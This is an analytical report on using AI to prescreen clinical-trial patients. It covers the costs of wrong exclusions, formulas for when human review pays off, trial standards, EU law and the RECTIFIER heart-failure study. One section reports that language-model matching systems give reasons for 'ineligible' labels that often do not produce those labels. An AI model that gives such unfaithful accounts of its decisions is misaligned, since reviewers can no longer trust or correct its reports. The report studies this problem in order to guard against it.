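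A hospital pays its coordinators to follow up wrong inclusions, often without reimbursement, whereas a wrong exclusion mostly harms the patient and the trial's sponsor. Qian cites industry estimates that each day of delay costs a sponsor $600,000 to $8 million in lost revenue. In a trial that recruits one participant a day across all its sites, each missed participant would delay the end of recruitment by about a day. The average loss must be much smaller than these estimates, because most experimental drugs never reach the market and so earn nothing. Even so, a sponsor has reason to want many more exclusions checked than a hospital would pay for.

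### A measured trade-off in Alzheimer's trials

Alzheimer's researchers have measured this trade-off for a blood test that can rule people out before an expensive scan. In *ALTITUDE‐AD*, Feaster, Mangeshkar and colleagues (2025) describe a trial conducted by their company, Acumen Pharmaceuticals. Candidates at North American sites first had a blood test for p-tau217, a protein linked to amyloid in the brain. The 48% with high enough levels went on to a scan or a spinal fluid test, and 81% of them passed. Screening cost about $15 million, compared with a projected $25 million without the blood test.

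The company didn't scan the people whom the blood test ruled out, so it doesn't know how many of them were eligible. The number may have been small. About 39% of all candidates passed both tests (48% passed the blood test, and 81% of those passed the scan). That is close to the 40% whose scans were positive in the company's previous trial, though the candidates in the two trials may have differed.

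The losses are much larger in *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease*, which looked at people with no memory problems. To find 100 people with raised amyloid, a trial would need to screen 329 if everyone had a spinal fluid test, but 677 if a blood test came first. At the same rate of raised amyloid, about 206 of those 677 people would have it, and the blood test would wrongly exclude about 106 of them, more than half.

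Researchers running a trial with thousands of volunteers might accept that loss to avoid hundreds of spinal taps, but researchers who struggle to find volunteers could not.

### When the label alone justifies an exclusion

A simple formula can compare the two errors. Let *p* be the chance that a patient is eligible, given the label and everything else staff know. Let *C*(exclusion) be the cost of ruling out an eligible patient and *C*(inclusion) the cost of advancing an ineligible one.

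If staff exclude the patient, they are wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*(exclusion). If they pass the patient on, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(inclusion). Excluding without further checks is cheaper when

*p* × *C*(exclusion) < (1 − *p*) × *C*(inclusion),

which rearranges to

*p* < *C*(inclusion) / [*C*(inclusion) + *C*(exclusion)].

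In the 1,000-patient example, *p* is the false omission rate of 2.3%, so among patients labeled ineligible, about 43 are truly ineligible for each one who is eligible (855/20). The label alone therefore justifies exclusion unless a wrong exclusion is more than about 43 times as bad as a wrong inclusion. A hospital that considers missing a participant 30 times as bad as following up a false lead should accept the label, but one that considers it 60 times as bad should not rely on the label alone.

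This break-even ratio, (1 − *p*)/*p*, varies widely between the systems and patient pools described earlier:

| Patients labelled ineligible by | Share who are eligible (*p*) | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE, lower cut-off | 0.3% | about 330 |
| Syed and colleagues' system | 1.5% | 68 |
| The 1,000-patient example | 2.3% | 43 |
| TRIAGE, preset cut-off | 5.2% | 18 |
| The same example on a specialist's clinic list | 8.3% | 11 |
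| GPT-4.5 in PANCR-AI | 16% | 5 |

A hospital that considers a wrong exclusion 30 times as bad as a wrong inclusion should accept the labels in the first three rows and question those in the last three. The ratio of 68 for Syed and colleagues' system is based on only two wrong exclusions, so the true ratio could be very different.

Each *p* in the table is also an average over many patients. For the women in the earlier example whose PIK3CA result never reached the record, *p* would be 40% if the system counted the missing result as a failure. Excluding them would make sense only if a wrong exclusion cost less than 1.5 times as much as a wrong inclusion.

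### How the threshold rises with each stage

The cost of a wrong inclusion depends on how many later checks could still catch it. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that a chart review costs $15 in staff time and catches 90% of the ineligible patients who reach it. Formal screening costs $3,000 and catches 98% of the rest. Enrolling an ineligible patient costs $50,000 in harm and damaged data. An extra participant is worth $20,000 to the trial, and half of the eligible patients would enrol, so a wrong exclusion costs $10,000. The assumed enrolment rate is slightly cautious, because 55% to 80% of eligible patients agreed to enrol when invited in studies that Kern cites.

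At prescreening, the expected cost of a wrong inclusion is $15 for the chart review, plus $300 for the one in ten who reach formal screening (10% of $3,000), plus $100 for the few who enrol (10% × 2% × $50,000), or $415 in total. The same method gives the later costs:

| Decision | Expected cost of a wrong inclusion | Exclude if the chance of eligibility is below |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to read the full chart | $415 | 4% |
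| Whether to start formal screening | $4,000 | 29% |
| Whether to enrol the patient | $50,000 | 83% |

Staff should therefore keep patients whose eligibility is uncertain at prescreening, but require strong evidence of eligibility before enrolling anyone. A coordinator may be right to keep a patient even if an investigator later rightly rejects that patient on the same evidence.

Of the $415, $15 pays for the chart review and $400 comes from the risk that it misses an ineligible patient. If the review caught 99% of ineligible patients instead of 90%, the expected cost would fall to $55 and the threshold to about 0.5%. With *p* at 2.3%, a hospital should accept the AI's exclusions if its review catches 90% of ineligible patients, but read the charts if it catches 99%.

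The formula covers only the choice between excluding the patient and passing them on. A two-minute check of the deciding criterion takes less time than a full chart review, so it can be worthwhile even when *p* is below the threshold.

### Who is missed when records are fragmented

Missing information can raise *p* sharply. *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* reports an extreme case in which specialists had proposed 30 patients as eligible for a trial, and a system that treated criteria as unmet when information was missing would have rejected all of them. A system that allowed for missing information kept all 30, but it also listed 119 other patients for staff to consider.

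Gaps of this kind are common. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* compared records at five hospitals with the criteria of 15 trials and found only 35% of the required data in structured fields, which hold coded entries. For data on other illnesses and medicines, the share was about 10%. Language models can also read the free text, where doctors record much of the rest. But most US record systems don't capture care given elsewhere, and social circumstances partly determine which patients move between providers, according to *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*. Even All of Us, a US research program with more than 850,000 participants, may be missing a significant amount of record data, according to *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*.

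Winship Cancer Institute says that prescreening errors disproportionately affect patients from underrepresented groups, whose records may be more fragmented, but it gives no figures. The best figure is still the 7-point gap in Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues' study, which comes from a measure that combines wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions.

A difference in sensitivity between groups of patients can change whether a hospital should accept an exclusion. Suppose that 10% of patients are eligible and specificity is 95%, whether records are complete or fragmented. If the system finds 85% of eligible patients with complete records, 1.7% of its exclusions in that group are wrong, and the break-even ratio is 57. If it finds only 60% of those with fragmented records, 4.5% of its exclusions are wrong, and the ratio is 21. A hospital that considers a wrong exclusion 30 times as bad as a wrong inclusion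 should accept the label for the first group and question it for the second. If it applied the overall average to everyone, it would keep missing eligible patients with fragmented records, and the trial would show less about how the drug works for them.

Correct exclusions can also affect some groups more than others. *Eligibility Criteria Perpetuate Disparities in Enrollment and Participation of Black Patients* applied traditional trial criteria to patients with pancreatic cancer. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 1.9 times the odds of being ineligible because of low levels of albumin, a blood protein, and 2.8 times the odds because of hepatitis C. A perfectly accurate AI system would reproduce these differences. Checking its labels wouldn't remove them because they come from the criteria, which only the people who write protocols can change.

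Data from formal screening show little about who is lost before that stage, because they include only people who reached it. *Participant characteristics and exclusion from phase 3/4 industry funded trials* found that women failed screening slightly more often than men, and that the link between Black race and screening failure was weak and inconsistent. *How exclusion criteria can hinder eligibility for lung cancer studies* warns that some staff also rule out patients from ethnic minorities because of assumptions about language or culture, which no analysis of written criteria would detect.

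### Whether a wrong exclusion is really worse

There is only weak evidence that a missed patient loses a better treatment, though people who favor lenient screening often assume it. In *Survival Benefit Associated With Participation in Clinical Trials of Anticancer Drugs*, Iskander and colleagues (2024) pooled 85 comparisons between trial participants and patients in routine care. Overall, participants' risk of death at any given time was 24% lower. But trials tend to accept healthier patients, and the difference shrank to 15% in studies that matched the two groups on eligibility. In the high-quality studies it was 9%, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 5% higher, so it could have been due to chance.

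In remarks quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers called this reassuring because it gives no evidence that patients who can't join a trial lose a chance to live longer. *Benefits of Participation in Clinical Trials*, which combines earlier reviews from several fields of medicine, is more favorable. It concludes that taking part may help and that no review found harm, but warns that the underlying comparisons are observational. A separate analysis of 128 trials, summarized by MDedge, found that experimental cancer drugs improved survival slightly but caused much more toxicity than the control treatments in the same trials.

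A hospital therefore shouldn't count lost survival time as part of the average harm from a wrong exclusion. The patient still loses a choice that many would want to make for themselves, and a few trial drugs do turn out to help a great deal, though nobody can know in advance which ones.

How much a wrong exclusion harms the trial also depends on whether the trial has room. If 30 eligible patients are competing for 10 places, missing one of them changes who takes part but not how many, so the trial loses nothing. In the French study of older patients, a lack of places was the reason in 23.8% of cases where a patient referred to a phase I unit didn't sign a consent form. Fairness still matters when a trial is full, particularly if the system keeps missing the same group.

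Following up patients who turn out to be ineligible also takes time away from other patients. Hilton, Buckley and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variations in patient screening and recruitment*, studied a UK trial for women with urinary incontinence. Staff at seven sites identified 771 possible candidates from clinic notes, and 284 of them were eligible. Sites that screened more women recruited more, but they recruited a smaller share of those they screened.

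Hilton and colleagues then asked the 11 staff who did the screening to judge the same 20 written cases, of which 14 described eligible women and six described ineligible ones. The staff made 20 wrong exclusions (13% of the judgements about eligible women) and 14 wrong inclusions (21% of those about ineligible women). The more lenient screeners didn't work at sites that recruited more, which suggests that leniency alone does little for recruitment, although 11 people are too few to be sure.

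### What happened when AI pointed out more candidates

Missing a patient also matters less if they probably wouldn't have enrolled anyway. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) tested whether notifying doctors about candidates raises enrolment in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*. They randomly assigned 20,707 patients at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, two-thirds to a notification group and one-third to a control group. In the notification group, AI models checked each new scan report for signs that the cancer was growing and that the patient would soon need a different treatment. When they found these signs, the patient's oncologist received an email listing trials that matched the tumor's genetics.

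The emails made no detectable difference to enrolment in treatment trials. Over about 17 months, 2.20% of the notification group and 2.03% of the control group enrolled. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to 0.58 percentage points. Among the 2,127 patients the AI flagged at least once, enrolment was 18.05% in the notification group and 18.50% in the control group.

For half of the notification group, a research assistant checked each case before the email went out. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails (23%), most often because the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases (96) or no measurable tumor (76). The AI had misread the reports in 46 cases, and the patient had already started a new treatment in 30. Kern attributes the lack of effect largely to these rejections. That seems doubtful, because more than three-quarters of the emails passed the check, and enrolment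 was no higher among patients whose doctors received only checked emails.

Mazor and colleagues suggest other reasons. Many oncologists at a specialist center already knew which trials were open in their field, and the emails arrived two or three days after the scan. In an earlier pilot, the team had found that some patients were matched to trials that were full, and others failed criteria unrelated to genetics. A hospital where doctors know less about trials might see a larger effect. A useful effect at Dana-Farber is also possible, since the top of the confidence interval would mean about 29% more enrolments.

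*From matching to facilitation*, a commentary on the trial, concludes that more accurate matching alone is unlikely to raise enrolment much. The trial doesn't quite show that, because it compared emails with no emails, not accurate matches with inaccurate ones. It also didn't test the effect of recovering patients whom an AI system had wrongly excluded. But its results are a good reason not to count every recovered patient as a new participant.

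The threshold can account for the share of eligible patients who would enrol. At the Connecticut center described earlier, 86 of 482 eligible patients (18%) entered a treatment study. If 18% of eligible patients enrol instead of half, the cost of a wrong exclusion in the invented example falls from $10,000 to about $3,600, and the threshold for reading a chart rises from 4% to about 10%. The hospital should then accept the label even on the specialist's clinic list, where 8.3% of exclusions are wrong.

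A trial for a rare mutation could lead to the opposite conclusion. If half of the eligible patients would enrol and each participant were worth $200,000 because the trial might otherwise close, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%, and the hospital shouldn't exclude anyone in the 1,000-patient example on the label alone. Wrong exclusions are clearly the worse error in such a trial, though wrong inclusions probably cost more in one that is already full.

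## The case for human review of ineligibility decisions

A hospital could ask a person to review every patient whom its AI system labels ineligible. The argument for doing so is that wrong exclusions do harm, they stay hidden unless someone looks, a reviewer can correct many of them, and the corrections are worth the time they take. If any of these claims is false for a particular trial, the hospital has no reason to review every exclusion.

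### How well each step holds

The harm from a wrong exclusion varies too much from trial to trial to support a general rule. For example, missing one patient does no harm to a trial that is already full.

The claim that wrong exclusions stay hidden is the best supported, because it follows from how sites organize the work. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls such errors "largely invisible". However, this only justifies reviewing some exclusions. Reading a random 200 of a hospital's 875 excluded charts would show roughly how often the system wrongly excluded patients, but it wouldn't recover the eligible patients among the other 675.

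There is less evidence that a person can correct many of the errors. Parikh's staff caught some of the software's mistakes, but the study didn't count how many wrong exclusions they reversed. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* calls a human and an AI working together the safest arrangement. It says a randomized evaluation, apparently Parikh's, improved both accuracy and efficiency, but the final results showed no saving in time.

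Whether reviewing exclusions is worth a person's time depends on how much they have to read, how many errors they find and how many new ones they make.

### A physician who checks only the failures

den Hamer, Schoor and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials*, proposed an early form of this review. Most of them had a financial interest in myTomorrows, a Dutch company that helps patients and doctors look for treatment options, and the company funded the work. They used ten synthetic patient profiles, each with a different disease, and searched trial registries for studies that might suit each patient. An early OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, then decided whether the profile contained enough information to judge each criterion and, if so, whether the patient met it. One failed criterion ruled out the trial. A coordinator usually searches the other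 way, checking many patients against one trial, but a wrong failure has the same effect.

The model classified 146 patient-trial pairs, of which 65 were eligible. It accepted 32 of the eligible pairs and wrongly rejected the other 33. It correctly rejected 68 of the 81 ineligible pairs and wrongly accepted 13. About a third of its rejections (33 of 101) were wrong, compared with 2.3% in the 1,000-patient example.

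In the proposed design, a physician reviews only the 328 of 4,135 criteria that the model marked as failed. If the physician corrects every criterion wrongly marked as failed, the review recovers all 33 lost pairs and raises recall (sensitivity) from 0.5 to 1.0. This result is hypothetical because no physician carried out the review. Den Hamer and colleagues recommend that future research measure how often professionals miss these errors.

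The paper gives the precision after review as 0.71, but that is the figure before review. Precision is the share of pairs labelled eligible that really are eligible, which was initially 32 of 45. Once the physician restores the 33 eligible pairs that were wrongly excluded, it should be 65 of 78, or 0.83.

Even a precision of 0.83 could be an overestimate, because the model also missed 43 criteria that patients failed. At least 13 of these belong to the 13 wrongly accepted pairs. The other 30 could belong to pairs that the model rejected for a mistaken reason although the patient was ineligible. If a physician corrects the mistaken reason and checks nothing else, the ineligible pair is accepted. In the worst case this happens 30 times and precision falls to 65 of 108, or 0.60. When the stated reason is wrong, the label is unfounded, but the patient may still be ineligible, so the reviewer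 has to check the other criteria.

The physician may also have to correct several errors to recover one pair. The model recorded an average of 3.2 failed criteria for each pair it rejected, and if the patient is eligible, all of those failures are errors. A physician who has a 90% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, would recover only 73% of the eligible pairs with three errors (0.9³).

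Den Hamer and colleagues warn that their software reduces a physician's work by less than 92%, even though only 328 of 4,135 criteria need checking. The software couldn't process another 36 trials, which a physician would have to read in full. If those trials also averaged 28 criteria, the physician would check about 1,350 of 5,150 criteria, or 26%. The saving is also measured against a physician who checks every criterion of every trial without AI. Coordinators who stop at the first failed gatekeeper criterion check far fewer, so they would save less work.

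Two-thirds of the failures that the physician would review (220 of 328) were wrong. Of these, 187 arose because the model judged a criterion without enough information in the profile. Answering "unknown" in those cases would have cut the physician's review by more than half. The exact rates matter little, since the model is obsolete and the reference answers came from one medical professional who was checking the model's output. Still, a hospital should find out why its system wrongly marks patients as failing criteria before it pays people to correct the errors.

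### When the review pays for itself

The earlier formula compared excluding a patient with passing them on. A review is a third option, and its value depends on the reviewer as well as the label. Let *p* again be the chance that a patient labelled ineligible is in fact eligible. Let *d* be the share of wrong exclusions that the reviewer corrects, *w* the share of correct exclusions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *R* the cost of reviewing one patient. The review pays for itself when

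*p* × *d* × *C*(exclusion) > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *C*(inclusion).

Human review of an exclusion is worthwhile when the expected gain from recovering an eligible patient exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from letting an ineligible patient through.

The previous section's invented costs are $45 an hour for staff time, $10,000 for a wrong exclusion, and an expected $4,000 for formally screening a patient whose exclusion the reviewer wrongly overturned. At $45 an hour, a chart that takes 37 minutes, the average in Parikh's study, costs about $28 to review. With *p* at 2.3%, a perfect reviewer would gain about $229 per chart, and each percentage point of *w* would cost about $39.

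| Correct exclusions wrongly overturned (*w*) | Total cost per chart | Wrong exclusions the reviewer must correct (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $28 | more than 12% |
| 1% | $67 | more than 29% |
| 5% | $223 | more than 98% |
| 10% | $419 | the review can't pay |

In this example, a reviewer's mistakes about ineligible patients can easily be a bigger drawback than the time the review takes. The labels correctly exclude 855 patients and wrongly exclude 20, so a reviewer who overturns even a small share of the correct exclusions sends many ineligible patients to formal screening. If the reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 wrong exclusions, the review is worthwhile only if they overturn fewer than about 24 of the 855 correct ones.

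A site may run out of staff time before money. Reading 875 charts at 37 minutes each takes 540 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work for one coordinator. Some patients would have started another treatment by the time the coordinator reached the last chart. If the site also read the 125 charts labelled eligible, it would have read all 1,000, and the AI system would have saved it no reading.

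| What the coordinator reads | Total hours | Hours per patient recovered, if all 20 are found | Hours per patient recovered, if 12 are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chart, 37 minutes | 540 | 27 | 45 |
| Full chart, 20 minutes | 292 | 15 | 24 |
| Deciding criterion, 2 minutes | 29 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A patient found through review may still decline to take part or fail formal screening. If only 18% of these patients entered a treatment study, as in Connecticut, a full review that found 12 of the 20 would take 250 hours for each participant gained. That might be justified in a trial for a rare disease, but most trials could probably recruit more people by spending the time in other ways, such as talking to patients already known to be eligible.

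Human review also requires paid staff time. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out that most trial agreements and site budgets don't cover the extra checking that AI systems require. It warns that work without funding or a named person to do it probably won't happen.

### Checking only the deciding criterion

A coordinator can check an exclusion by reviewing only the criteria that the system recorded as failed. If the patient is actually eligible, all of those recorded failures are mistakes. The coordinator can stop after confirming one failure, because one is enough to rule the patient out. For most patients, this means checking one criterion.

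The two minutes in the table don't include following up on doubtful exclusions. Suppose the short check catches 12 of the 20 wrong exclusions and also raises doubts about 2% of the correct ones, or 17 patients. Full reviews of these 29 charts would take another 18 hours, bringing the total to 47 hours. If those reviews confirm that the 12 patients are eligible, the process takes about four hours per eligible patient found. Fully reviewing every exclusion would take 45 hours per patient if it found the same number.

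A full review might find more of the wrongly excluded patients than the short check does. If it found all 20 and the short check found only 5, it would recover 15 more patients in about 500 more hours, or 33 hours each. At $45 an hour, that is about $1,500 per patient, much less than the $10,000 that a wrong exclusion costs in the example. Whether a site should go beyond the short check therefore depends on how many errors the check misses, which nobody appears to have measured in trial screening.

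The check works only if the coordinator sees the relevant evidence, including the latest result for any measure that can change. It is also harder to apply to systems that label patients by an overall score, because a low score may not be due to any single criterion.

The reason a system gives for an "ineligible" label may not be what produced the label. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports a test of this on several matching systems built on language models. The researchers edited the records of patients whom a system had labelled ineligible so that its stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. The best system changed its label to "eligible" in 65% of cases and the worst in 27%. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid, so invalid edits explain some of the unchanged labels. But even if none of the invalid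 edits changed a label, the best system would have changed its label in only about 81% of the cases with valid edits.

A coordinator who corrects a mistaken fact shouldn't simply rerun the system and accept the second result, because the system may still exclude the patient for a reason it didn't list, or for no sound reason. Someone has to check the remaining criteria.

The same researchers built VERDICT to avoid this problem. A language model translates the protocol and the patient's record into formal statements, and marks each fact as observed, assumed or unresolved. A logic solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, then produces the label. If the patient is ineligible, the solver also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to make the patient eligible. A reviewer who checks all of those facts has checked everything that makes the patient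 ineligible in the system's version of the case.

The language model can still misread the record or the protocol before the solver starts. VERDICT's answers differed from the reference answers on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs from a public test set with synthetic patients. In 31 of these cases, it had filled a gap in the record differently from the people who wrote the reference answers, and in 10 it had misinterpreted the text. It makes sense for reviewers to check the facts marked as assumed first.

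Written rules don't fully solve the problem of missing facts in ordinary language-model systems. The researchers gave two such systems explicit rules for missing information, applied to each criterion in turn, but the systems reached the decision the rules required in only 71% to 81% of cases. A site that has set a rule for each criterion should test whether its system follows those rules.

### Objections to relying on a reviewer

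One objection is that people are bad at finding rare errors. At 37 minutes per chart, a reviewer in the 1,000-patient example would read charts for more than three days per wrong exclusion, and could easily start to skim. No study seems to have measured how many wrong exclusions coordinators miss under these conditions.

A site could measure this itself by adding to the pile some charts of patients it knows to be eligible, falsely labeled "ineligible". It could use patients who have already passed formal screening, if the reviewer saw their records only as they stood at prescreening. If the reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted charts, the estimate of *d* would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. The planted charts would also raise the share of wrong exclusions in the pile from 2.3% to 4.5%, so reviewers might do worse in ordinary work, when errors are rarer. The site should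 tell staff in advance that it uses planted charts, or they may reasonably feel tricked by their manager.

Reviewers may also defer to the label because of automation bias. When given wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists described earlier still gave correct ratings 45.5% of the time, and the inexperienced ones 19.8% of the time. If coordinators corrected wrong exclusions at those rates, a full review would take 59 hours per recovered patient at the higher rate and 136 at the lower. At the 74% rate for high-trust doctors who made their own diagnosis first, it would take 36 hours. These rates come from other medical tasks, so they show how much *d* could vary but not what it would be in prescreening.

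Some direct evidence supports the objection that reviewers may be less accurate than the tool. The trial screener in Texas found 4 of 11 eligible patients, while the adapted TrialGPT found 9. Reviewing exclusions can only add patients, so even a poor reviewer doesn't make the system miss more eligible ones. But a poor reviewer can waste time and let in ineligible patients. The Texas screener wrongly included 1 of 44 ineligible patients, or 2.3%. With a *d* of 36% and a *w* of 2.3%, reading a full chart in the invented example would cost about $117 and gain only about $83.

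Those rates come from very few patients, and they describe the screener's performance on all eligible patients, not just those the tool missed. A reviewer may do worse on the missed patients if they are hard for everyone to identify. But people and software often make mistakes for different reasons. A busy screener may overlook an eligible patient with a long chart whom software could easily find. Software may wrongly exclude a patient because it treated a missing test as a negative result, which a coordinator who checks that criterion could spot. The more the reviewer's errors differ from the software's, the more missed patients the reviewer will recover, even if the reviewer is less accurate overall.

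### What trial standards require

A hospital might want a person to review exclusions even when the review isn't otherwise worthwhile, so that somebody is accountable for each decision. Existing trial standards only partly support this.

ICH's E6(R3) guideline defines a trial participant as someone who takes part in a trial and is expected to receive the product under study or serve as a control. A patient ruled out at prescreening doesn't meet this definition, so the provisions that protect participants mostly don't cover them. The guideline doesn't require a person to review each patient a site excludes.

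Some parts of the guideline are still relevant to prescreening. Trial designers should avoid unnecessarily excluding particular populations, and participants should represent the people the product is meant to help. This principle concerns groups rather than individual charts, but a system that kept missing patients with fragmented records would work against it. Sponsors should also look for risks in participant selection and computer systems, and consider how likely each harm is, how easy it is to detect and how much it would affect participants and results. Wrong exclusions are hard to detect, so sponsors have reason to ask how a site checks for them.

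Under the guideline, a site that deploys a computer system specifically for trials should also validate it in proportion to the risks to participants and the importance of the data. A site must also keep its screening log and any other essential records it produces about recruitment and screening before the trial. These provisions would help an auditor find out how a site used its AI system, but a site could satisfy them without anyone opening the charts of excluded patients.

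*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* argues that under these rules the investigator can't delegate the eligibility decision to software. An AI system is a tool that staff use, so responsibility doesn't pass to the system or its vendor. The review recommends a documented human decision between the AI's output and the site's screening log.

The paper's example of such a decision, however, is a coordinator who confirms a patient the model has put forward before adding them to the log. This one-sided review leaves the exclusions unchecked. The paper justifies the checkpoint on the grounds that missing an eligible patient is a recruitment loss, whereas enrolling an ineligible one is a major protocol deviation. An inspector can find an ineligible participant in the trial's files, but can't easily find an eligible patient who never entered them. Investigators who worry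 about inspections therefore have good reason to check inclusions first, even in trials where wrong exclusions do more harm.

### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The consent exception will rarely apply at prescreening, because nobody has contacted the patient yet.

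Whether Article 22 applies depends partly on what people do with the label. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. If a coordinator actually reviews each patient, the decision isn't solely automated, but if the software drops patients whose names nobody sees, no person has made a decision about them. Some sites fall between these cases because a coordinator approves a long list of exclusions without checking any. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an automated score can itself count as the decision when the person who acts on it relies on it heavily, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. Signing off on 875 exclusions without checking them may therefore give a hospital little legal protection,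 and it wouldn't recover any patients who were wrongly excluded.

The decision must also affect the patient significantly. Losing the chance to join a trial could matter a great deal to someone who has run out of standard treatments, and much less to someone who would only have answered a questionnaire. No court has settled whether missing a trial counts as a significant effect. An EU hospital that never shows its exclusions to a person is therefore taking a legal risk, though it is unclear whether it is breaking Article 22. In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, so a British hospital would need to check those instead.

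The EU's AI Act probably supports human review less than people might expect, because it requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* concludes that it does cover a commercial language model used to prescreen patients, because the model is a tool for running the research.

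One high-risk category covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* includes healthcare services from public authorities among these. The European Commission gives a high-risk example in which a public authority uses AI to suggest personalized invitations to preventive screening, such as mammograms, and to evaluate who is eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the category, as long as nobody uses its output to exclude people or otherwise influence their access.

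An AI system that labels patients ineligible for a trial resembles the first example, since the label can keep a patient from being invited. But a trial tests an unproven treatment, and it is far from clear that a place in one is an essential public service. None of the Commission's examples for this category concerns trial recruitment. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* concludes that the category doesn't clearly cover prescreening and that most systems of this kind aren't medical devices, which can also be classed as high-risk. A public hospital has more reason to seek legal advice than a private research site, because the category concerns services from public authorities.

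No site has to meet the high-risk requirements for this category yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, may clarify how to classify borderline systems. For now, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* identifies two duties that matter for most trial software: organizations must ensure staff understand the AI they use, and people must know when they are interacting with an AI system. The second duty doesn't help a patient whom software rules out from records alone, because that patient never interacts with the software.

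Neither European law would normally apply to a US hospital that screens its own patients in the US. The hospital would still have the ICH guideline, which largely lets the site and the sponsor decide whether to review exclusions.

### Verification or appeal

VERDICT's developers ask for more than these rules clearly require. They want either human verification or an appeal whenever software would deny a patient a clinician's review. They worry that a detailed logical explanation can look authoritative even when the language model extracted the wrong fact at the start.

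An appeal is of little use at prescreening, because most patients don't know that anyone considered them. The remaining safeguard is for a person to verify the label, but the developers don't specify how much of the record that person should check. Checking the deciding criterion could reasonably be enough, if the coordinator reads the original evidence and has the authority to overturn the label. Approving the AI's explanation without opening the record shouldn't count as verification, because the explanation may contain the mistake that the check is meant to find.

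Accountability also requires an accurate record of what people did. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* recommends that an inspector be able to reconstruct which version of the model produced an output, which data it used, who reviewed the output and what they decided. If nobody reviewed an exclusion, the record should show this, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the AI's label for a coordinator's judgement.

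## Choosing which exclusions a person reviews

Reading all 875 exclusions in the earlier example would take about 292 hours, so most sites will have to choose which ones a person reviews. Review designs differ in which patients reach a reviewer and which errors they miss. In the design that takes the least staff time, no one reviews any exclusions.

### One-sided review in a heart failure trial

The best evidence on one-sided review comes from a randomized study of RECTIFIER, the heart failure trial screening system mentioned earlier. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* (Blood, 2025) describes how the study worked. A database query first selected patients aged 18 to 90 with a diagnosis of heart failure, a measurement of the heart's pumping strength in the past 24 months and a recent visit to the hospital group. The researchers then randomly divided 4,476 of these patients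 into two groups. Staff screened one group by hand. In the other, RECTIFIER checked the clinical notes against 13 more criteria before staff became involved. Staff had the same number of screening hours each week for each group.

The study's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, mentions only an "abbreviated final review by study staff" after the AI's screening, which could mean a review of every patient. But according to the announcement of the results, Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients whom RECTIFIER had assessed as eligible. By that account, they didn't review those it labelled ineligible.

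| | Screened by hand | Screened with RECTIFIER |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The main outcome was the time to establish eligibility, according to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025). Patients in the AI group had their eligibility established at about 1.8 times the rate of the others. The effect on enrolment is less certain because only 54 people enrolled. The 95% confidence interval for the enrolment ratio between the groups, calculated from the counts, runs from about 1.05 to 3.2.

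RECTIFIER seems to have helped mainly by increasing the number of charts screened. Blood gives eligibility rates of 21% to 22% for both men and women in both groups, although only 12.7% of the whole manual group were found eligible. The most likely explanation is that the higher rates count only patients whose screening was finished. If so, staff working by hand finished about 1,300 of their 2,234 charts, while the AI group finished nearly all of its 2,242. At the same rate, the manual group's roughly 900 unfinished charts would have included about 200 eligible patients.

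One-sided review probably lost far fewer eligible patients. In an earlier test, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and study staff had 90.1%, according to *AI Screens Patients for Clinical Trials With Greater Accuracy Than Staff*. That test used the records of 1,894 patients, with an average of 120 notes each (Mass General Brigham's *AI screens heart failure patients for clinical trial eligibility*). If the tool did equally well in the randomized study, it wrongly excluded about 38 eligible patients (458/0.923 − 458). If its specificity also matched the earlier test's 93.9%, those patients would be about 2.3% of its exclusions.

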